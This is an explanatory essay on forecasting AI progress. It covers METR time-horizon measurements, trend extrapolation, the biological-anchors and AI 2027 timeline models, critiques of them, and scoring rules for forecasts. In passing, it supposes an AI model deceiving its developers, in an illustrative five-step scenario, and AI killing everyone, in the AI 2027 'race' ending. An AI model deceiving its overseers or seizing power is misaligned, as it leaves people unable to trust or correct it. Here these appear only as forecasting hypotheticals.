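Opus 4.6, the next model to set the leading result, appeared about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a corrected horizon of 4.9 hours. Growth from that value would have produced a horizon of about 9 hours at the fast doubling time and about 6.4 hours at the slow one. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours, above both, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the result was compatible with either rate.

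The corrected value came from a change METR made on 3 March 2026, when it removed a penalty on large values of β from its curve-fitting. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, and for strong models a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length (METR, 2026). Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In the same analysis, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This change lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve when few tasks are hard enough to constrain its far end. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model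 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

When METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview to the series in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The set has no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 that take 8 hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest, and about one such estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. For a model that can already do most of the tasks, the 50% point therefore depends on a few long tasks whose lengths are uncertain. All three projections in the table are above 16 hours, so this set of tasks could not have shown which was right.

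METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But the models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone who compares the new horizons with a projection from the old ones will have to allow for the change in tasks, as in January.

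### When a trend stops working

A benchmark score that has been rising by 12 points a year and now stands at 94% cannot rise by 12 points again, however much the models improve. Time horizons have no such limit in theory, but measuring them requires hard tasks, which are in limited supply. METR (2026) reported early in the year that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. As a test nears saturation, the leading models' scores bunch together near the top, and the confidence interval widens quickly on the upper side, as it did for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who ignores these signs may conclude that progress has stopped when the test can no longer measure it.

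A longer test solves this only for a while. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report and now works at METR, expected time horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. She added that "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down" at that length, AI Productivity reported. A project of several weeks usually consists of smaller jobs that several people or copies of a model could do at once.

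A measure can also become less representative of the work it is supposed to represent. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and AI models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so scores on such tasks may rise faster than the models' usefulness for other work.

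In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that this has already happened. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

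Some of the gap arises because METR's task times come from people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the project can be as much as ten times faster. Allowing for this still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards himself to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The slow growth is harder to interpret because staff may give a better model harder work, so its success rate could stay flat even as it became more useful. Still, a widening gap between test results and records of real use is the best available sign of drift, and a client who wants to know about office work should see both.

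Third, a trend can fail because whatever was driving it changes. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year because companies spend 2.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.6 times as many operations. Over three years, compute grows 64-fold. If spending stays flat instead, compute grows only about fourfold. A line fitted to past compute doesn't show whether spending is about to level off, so the researcher has to track spending separately. Signs of a slowdown include data centre delays and capital spending growing faster than the revenue that pays for it.

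The drivers of a trend can also speed up. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought help from AI models probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The disagreement matters for any projection because an acceleration that comes from spending should fade when the spending falls off, whereas one that comes from AI doing research could reinforce itself.

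Outsiders can do little to settle this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the material could help competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

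Even the published points fit more than one trend. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with no trend lines, with public models only and with a single family of models. A sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the points quite well. A forecaster who believes in the jump would expect slower growth next year than one who attributes all the gain to a steeper line.

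### Trends and judgement

The best argument for starting with a trend is that other people can check it. They can see which models the researcher included, try a different time window and see how much the answer changes. They can't check an expert's intuition this way, and experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

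This only partly favours trends, because a line fitted before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that combined a trend with judgement, which raised the estimate but not by enough. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecaster suspected that progress had sped up and so chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Then Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. From there, even the slow long-run rate would lead to nearly 40 hours by December.

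Trends don't explain why anything is growing, which is the argument against relying on them. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. This is a reasonable way to describe the past, but early in an S-shaped curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. The measurements alone therefore cannot rule out a slowdown two years ahead, and someone who understands chip supply or company finances may foresee one before it appears in the data.

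A forecast based on a trend still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which window of data to use. In METR's series, that choice alone makes the difference between a forecast of 19 hours and one of 93. A good researcher gives the results for several windows, says which one they prefer and why, and adjusts the result only if they state the reason and the size of the adjustment. A client can then dispute a claim such as "I have halved the growth rate because spending cannot keep doubling." Models that turn trends into dates for advanced AI have to make many such assumptions at once.

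## Building timeline models and scenarios

A timeline model combines several uncertain assumptions into a range of dates for an AI milestone. The modeller defines the milestone, lists the quantities that determine when AI will reach it, and gives each quantity a probability distribution, which shows how likely each value is. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the simulated dates is the headline forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain the modeller is.

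### A small model, step by step

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model with only three inputs. Its milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Companies will probably never face that choice, so there will be no record of the exact date. But the milestone is much narrower than AGI, and it depends on how much AI speeds up programmers, which researchers can try to measure.

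The model's inputs are today's speed-up, the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide, and a doubling time. The model assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. It subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference.

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

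The next step is to replace the single values with ranges. Suppose a modeller is 80% sure that the doubling time is between 2.5 and 10 months. Modellers often use a *lognormal* distribution for such a quantity, because it rules out negative values and allows a few very large ones. Its median here is the square root of 2.5 × 10, or 5 months. If the other two inputs stay fixed, the model gives a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by July 2027 and a 90% chance by about March 2030. The most likely month is December 2027, five months before the median, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. This gap between the most likely date and the median later caused confusion about AI 2027.

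The modeller changes one input at a time to find out which matters most. The alternative values in this table all come from the same update.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, an estimate from the staff surveys | November 2027 |
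| Speed-up needed is 32, the median in the team's full model | September 2028 |

Today's speed-up from AI affects the forecast most, shifting it by about two and a half years between the lowest and highest values. A good experiment on how much AI helps programmers now would narrow the forecast more than further debate about the threshold. METR has run such a study and measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. It thought these were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

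### Cotra's biological anchors

Much of the later work starts from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in July 2020. Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster.

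The model has four main inputs: the computing power it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how much a developer would spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year that the largest training budget buys enough computing power.

Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra estimated it from biology. A human brain might perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain would perform roughly 10²⁴ operations by age 30. A far higher anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Other anchors lie between these and assume a model about as large as the brain. Those estimates depend on how long the model must work before it gets feedback. If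 that takes a year instead of a second, each training example needs about 30 million times as much computation.

Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Her median date was about 2050, with a 10% chance by 2031. The report was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. But Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* pointed out that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars of funding.

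The main objection came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that brains and AI models use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A new technique could reduce the requirement by a factor that no biological comparison would predict. Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way of setting rough limits on the date, which is a much weaker claim than people make when they quote only the median.

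Two years later, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected. Possible regulation and the huge investment required were reasons to expect later dates.

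By 2026, some of the inputs could be checked. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had been about right on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong on algorithms. She had expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies the value of each operation by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had written in the report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. The mistake supports part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the model underestimated how much methods would improve, though they improved steadily rather than through one breakthrough.

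### How the team wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project used a timeline model mainly to support a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins in mid-2025 with the first AI agents, which can use a computer on someone's behalf. In early 2027 an American company automates its coding. Its AI systems then speed up AI research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. In one ending, called "race", AI kills everyone. In the other, called "slowdown", humanity survives, but a small group of technology executives and US officials holds most of the power.

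The team wrote the story one period at a time, choosing what seemed likely to happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same assumptions.

Tabletop exercises helped with the parts of the story that depend on people's decisions. Participants play governments, companies and other actors, and an organiser works out the consequences of their choices. A timeline model might predict automated coding in March 2027, but it can't predict whether the US president would hear about it or what China would do next. In an exercise, players have to make the decisions that settle such questions. If players in several games make the same choice for the same reason, a writer has some grounds for including it in a scenario.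 But the scenario drew on only about 25 exercises, too few to show precisely how likely a decision is, particularly since players risk nothing and the organisers choose whom to invite.

The timeline model was one of several research supplements. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder that the team used in 2026, so the forecast dates for the two are not directly comparable.

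Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The *time-horizon method* extrapolated METR's measurements to the point when AI could do sufficiently long tasks. It began with the 15-minute tasks that the best public model could complete 80% of the time, and assumed that this length would initially double every 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about how long the tasks had to be. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland set his so high partly because METR's tasks are neater than real work. The method then added a few months for making the system cheap and fast.

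The *benchmarks-and-gaps method* started from RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score, and then how many more months it would need before it could do real work at an AI company. They estimated each gap separately, such as the time AI would need to learn to handle large codebases or to work without automatic feedback. For working without feedback, Lifland's median was 6 months, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 45 months. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 18 months.

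Both methods assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way, and excluded wars, pandemics, serious supply problems and deliberate slowdowns. In April 2025 the time-horizon method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively.

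The story therefore moved faster than its own forecasters expected. A post on Astral Codex Ten explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggested reading the scenario as around the 80th percentile for speed. The scenario's website gained a note to this effect only in November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 as the team's median.

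### The argument over the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long post on the forums where many forecasters discuss their work. The critique argued that the models' forecast date came largely from the shape of a curve that the modellers had chosen with little justification.

Each forecaster had put at least 40% probability on time horizons growing faster than exponentially. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. This table uses the forecasters' median values from March 2025 and leaves out the allowance for cost and the help from AI research.

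| Task length needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's threshold takes more than two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months longer if it shrinks. Even an infinite number of shrinking doubling periods adds up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, passing any threshold by then, whatever its starting horizon. When one reader ran the whole model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because some of the simulated runs used other curves.

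titotal also showed how little the data could settle. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's measurements almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. In a larger comparison, six curves, each with some argument for it, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of them.

Other complaints were about what readers had been told. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which were quite different. A graph on the AI 2027 website, which team members also shared on social media, did not come from the model either. Lifland confirmed that the graph was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

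titotal found a mistake in the code by running the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The code was supposed to increase the speed-up from AI gradually, using the speed-up minus 1, as in the small model above. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the result should have been 1.87. Because the code left out the subtraction, it gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the median back by about nine months.

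The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In May, Lifland had already made changes that Johnson suggested or inspired. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns, where each advance takes more research effort than the last. This alone delayed his time-horizon median by 13 months. All the corrections together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

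But the team decided that it should have given the accelerating curve more weight, for two reasons. First, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Second, very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI system that has learned to manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one.

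titotal doubted this, because worked examples and tutorials are much more common for short tasks than for long ones, and language models learn from examples. Infinite horizons also seemed absurd to titotal, who pictured a task that would take a person forever. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the team means only that AI could do anything people can do, however long people take. Even on that definition, the argument shows that growth must accelerate *eventually* if such a system is ever to exist. It doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right rate, and the forecast depended on both.

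Outside readers disagreed about how much the critique mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised its substance but argued that it demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* called the critique phenomenal but defended using imperfect models. Its writer had earlier tried the simulation and set the probability of the accelerating curve to almost zero because the curve looked suspicious.

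### The revised dates of 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the median for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because it represented the automation of AI research better. Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder at the time was late 2029.

Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change to METR's revised data, results for new models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Unlike the other reasons, which came from measurements, this cut was a personal judgement about a threshold nobody can observe.

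For the August update, the team reduced its dependence on time horizons by also extrapolating coding speed-ups and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters weighted the methods differently from one another.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
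| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone accepts Lifland's median of January 2030 but sees a 30% chance that regulation or a voluntary pause will delay an Automated Coder beyond that date. Their overall chance of one arriving by then is 70% of 50%, or 35%. The forecasters also disagree about late dates more than the medians show. Kokotajlo puts a 10% chance on an Automated Coder arriving after April 2030, while Lifland puts the same chance on it arriving after October 2070.

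METR reported its findings on Anthropic in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was already making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

The whole team now expects a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a far later median, 2050, for a broadly similar milestone.

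The team made part of the new forecast by filtering the August model, keeping only the simulated runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November. Half of those runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates were later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

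Filtering is a standard way to use new evidence, but here it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model leaves out the real cause of the surprise, those runs may match what happened in November by chance and predict later events poorly. The team considered several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

The evidence from Anthropic is also hard to examine, and one sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

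### Why a detailed story is less likely

A probability distribution over dates leaves out most of what a reader might want to prepare for, such as who controls the first superintelligent system. A scenario writer has to fill in these details and keep them consistent. For example, if an AI company runs a million AI researchers in one chapter, it needs enough chips to run them.

But every added detail can turn out wrong. Suppose a scenario has five steps:

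1. An American company automates its coding by the end of 2028.
2. This makes its research much faster.
3. Chinese spies steal the resulting model.
4. The US government responds by helping the company to go faster.
5. The company misses signs that its model is deceiving it.

If the first step of a scenario has an 80% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the first two together have a 64% chance. The chance falls to 51% with the third step, 41% with the fourth and 33% with the fifth. The full story is twice as likely to be wrong as right, although a reader would find each step plausible. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

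The story's conclusion is more likely than the story itself, because the company could also lose control of its model without any theft.

Writing one period at a time also tends to make a scenario too fast. Suppose each of the five steps takes a median of 6 months, with an 80% range of 2 to 18 months. If the durations are lognormally distributed, the most likely duration for each step is just under 3 months, and a writer who chooses it every time will finish the story in about 14 months. The medians add up to 30 months, and the median for the whole sequence is longer still if the delays are independent. The small model has the same gap between the most likely value and the median, but here the gap recurs at every step.

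titotal's strongest complaint was about persuasion. The AI 2027 website had almost a million visitors within weeks, and some readers made life decisions because of it. titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but thought that attaching one to the other made both look like rigorous research. The warning would apply even if the code had contained no mistakes, because few readers of a story check its supplements.

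The scenario writers compare their work to war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Armies play these games to be better prepared, not because they expect a real war to unfold the same way. The writers also argue that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI timelines. In the project's reply to titotal, Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. Lifland would rather estimate, even roughly, the chance that it arrives before graduation. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and publishing the model lets critics find its flaws.

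titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The project agreed, but replied that such plans should then allow for AGI arriving soon. This defends putting some probability on early dates better than it defends telling one early story in detail. The writers' answer to that is to have more scenarios. They offered prizes for alternatives, and titotal wrote one, though without presenting it as a forecast. The project's next scenario was not a prediction either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

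### Grading the 2025 predictions

Detail makes a scenario easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the scenario had a score rising by 20 points over a period and it rose by 13, the pace was 65%.

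In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In a later note, based on data up to July, they raised the figure to "more like 75%", and in the August update they put it at 70% to 90%. The February figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction, the method they preferred, gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

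At 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts questioned what the 65% measured, since the figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole story, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the forecast at the time of grading, had since exceeded it. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. In November, the team estimated from METR's report that the research speed-up was also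 ahead of the story, by five months.

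## Updating and scoring forecasts, and judging a forecaster's record

Most forecasts are easier to grade than a scenario like AI 2027, because each assigns a probability to a question that will resolve. Until it does, the forecaster has to keep updating the probability, even when nothing happens.

Suppose that on 1 January a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a major government will ban the release of an AI model by the end of the year. She thinks that as long as no ban has come, the chance of one in the next month stays the same. The chance of a whole year without a ban is 80%, so the chance of half a year without one is √0.8, or 89.4%. If no ban has come by the end of June, her forecast should therefore be 10.6%. The same calculation gives 18.5% at the end of January, 15.4% at the end of March and 5.4% at the end of September, if there has been no ban by then.

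In a podcast interview, *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress* (Trazzi, 2022), Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, described a mistake people make when updating forecasts. Evidence of fast AI progress tends to arrive as big announcements, while the evidence against it is mostly days on which nothing happens. A forecaster should lower the probability of fast progress by a tiny amount on each quiet day and raise it by more when something big happens. Many people forget to make the small reductions.

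The mistake matters most when news finally comes. Suppose a government publishes a draft ban at the end of June, and such drafts are 1.5 times as likely when a ban is coming as when it isn't. A forecaster who had come down to 10.6% would now go up to 15%, while one who had stayed at 20% would go up to 27%, even though both had seen the same events.

The faster someone expects AI to progress, the more a period without major results should count against their view. Suppose major results arrive at random about once a month under one theory and about once every four months under another. A forecaster who finds the theories equally plausible should lower the probability of the faster one from 50% to 32% after a month without a major result, but raise it only to 65% after a month with exactly one.

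After a run of impressive language models in 2022, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the median date on a Metaculus question about advanced AI moved earlier. Lawsen considered whether newcomers excited by the news had caused the shift. A friend of his checked and found that the median had also moved among people who had forecast on the question before, though this doesn't show whether they moved too far.

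In the example of the ban, the forecaster is right to lower the forecast in a long series of small steps, though this too can look like a mistake, as if they should have seen where the number was heading. On 1 January there is a 10.6% chance of a ban by June, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and an 89.4% chance of no ban by then, which would lower it to 10.6%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 20%.

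In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while the less skilled made rare, large revisions or repeated their previous answer. Following the news closely could explain both the frequent small updates and the accuracy. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training. The trained group updated in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate, so people can learn to do both, although the experiment doesn't prove that one causes the other.

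Small updates may suit geopolitical forecasts better than AI forecasts. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to about 25%. Changing a forecast by two or three percentage points would have been far too small a response.

### Two scoring rules

Once a question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of 0 is perfect, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

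If the event happens, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and a logarithmic score of ln 0.1, or −2.30.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

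The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for confident mistakes. If an event happens, having forecast 1% instead of 10% makes the Brier score only a little worse but doubles the logarithmic penalty. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, so one careless answer could ruin a whole record. This severity is useful for questions about catastrophes, because a client needs to know whether a forecaster's 1% means 1% and not 10%.

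Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. Reporting 20% gives an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting 10% would give 0.17 and reporting zero would give 0.20, which are both worse because lower Brier scores are better.

Forecasts change over time, so platforms also need a rule for how to score them. Metaculus has used a time-weighted average. If a forecaster says 20% for four months and 50% for the next eight, and the event happens at the end, the Brier score is (4 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.25) ÷ 12, or 0.38. Scoring only the last forecast would give a better score of 0.25, but it would favor people who wait until the answer is obvious.

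Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose half of a set of questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another answers 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times out of ten in each group. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.09 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, call this ability *refinement* and show that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. They recommend judging expertise by the full Brier score because a forecaster can always make the calibration part arbitrarily small.

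### How little a short record proves

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, six or fewer will happen in about 12% of cases. If an overconfident forecaster's "80%" events really happen only 60% of the time, eight or more out of ten will still happen in about 17% of cases. So ten questions aren't enough to reliably tell the two apart. With 100 independent questions, 70 or fewer of the well-calibrated forecaster's events would happen in only about 1% of cases.

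Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent. One strong model can exceed the forecasts on five benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster who expected fast progress that year would then look right five times because of that one model.

In 2023 Metaculus studied its own AI forecasts after someone claimed they were barely better than chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the site's crowd forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering at random about 0.33. The researchers then simulated the same questions many times, assuming the crowd was perfectly calibrated, and it still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

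Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.24 for an event with a 40% chance of happening, but about 0.05 for one with a 5% chance. Forecasters can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same ones. Metaculus suspected that AI questions were harder than most, which would partly excuse its result, but it was judging its own product.

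The choice of scoring rule can change a ranking. Metaculus publishes an ordinary crowd forecast and a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme. On questions with numerical answers, the two did about equally well under a relative of the Brier score, but the ordinary crowd forecast did better under the logarithmic score. One of the researchers explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that making the forecast more extreme had added to the overconfidence.

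### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check both their best guesses and how sure they were.

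| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
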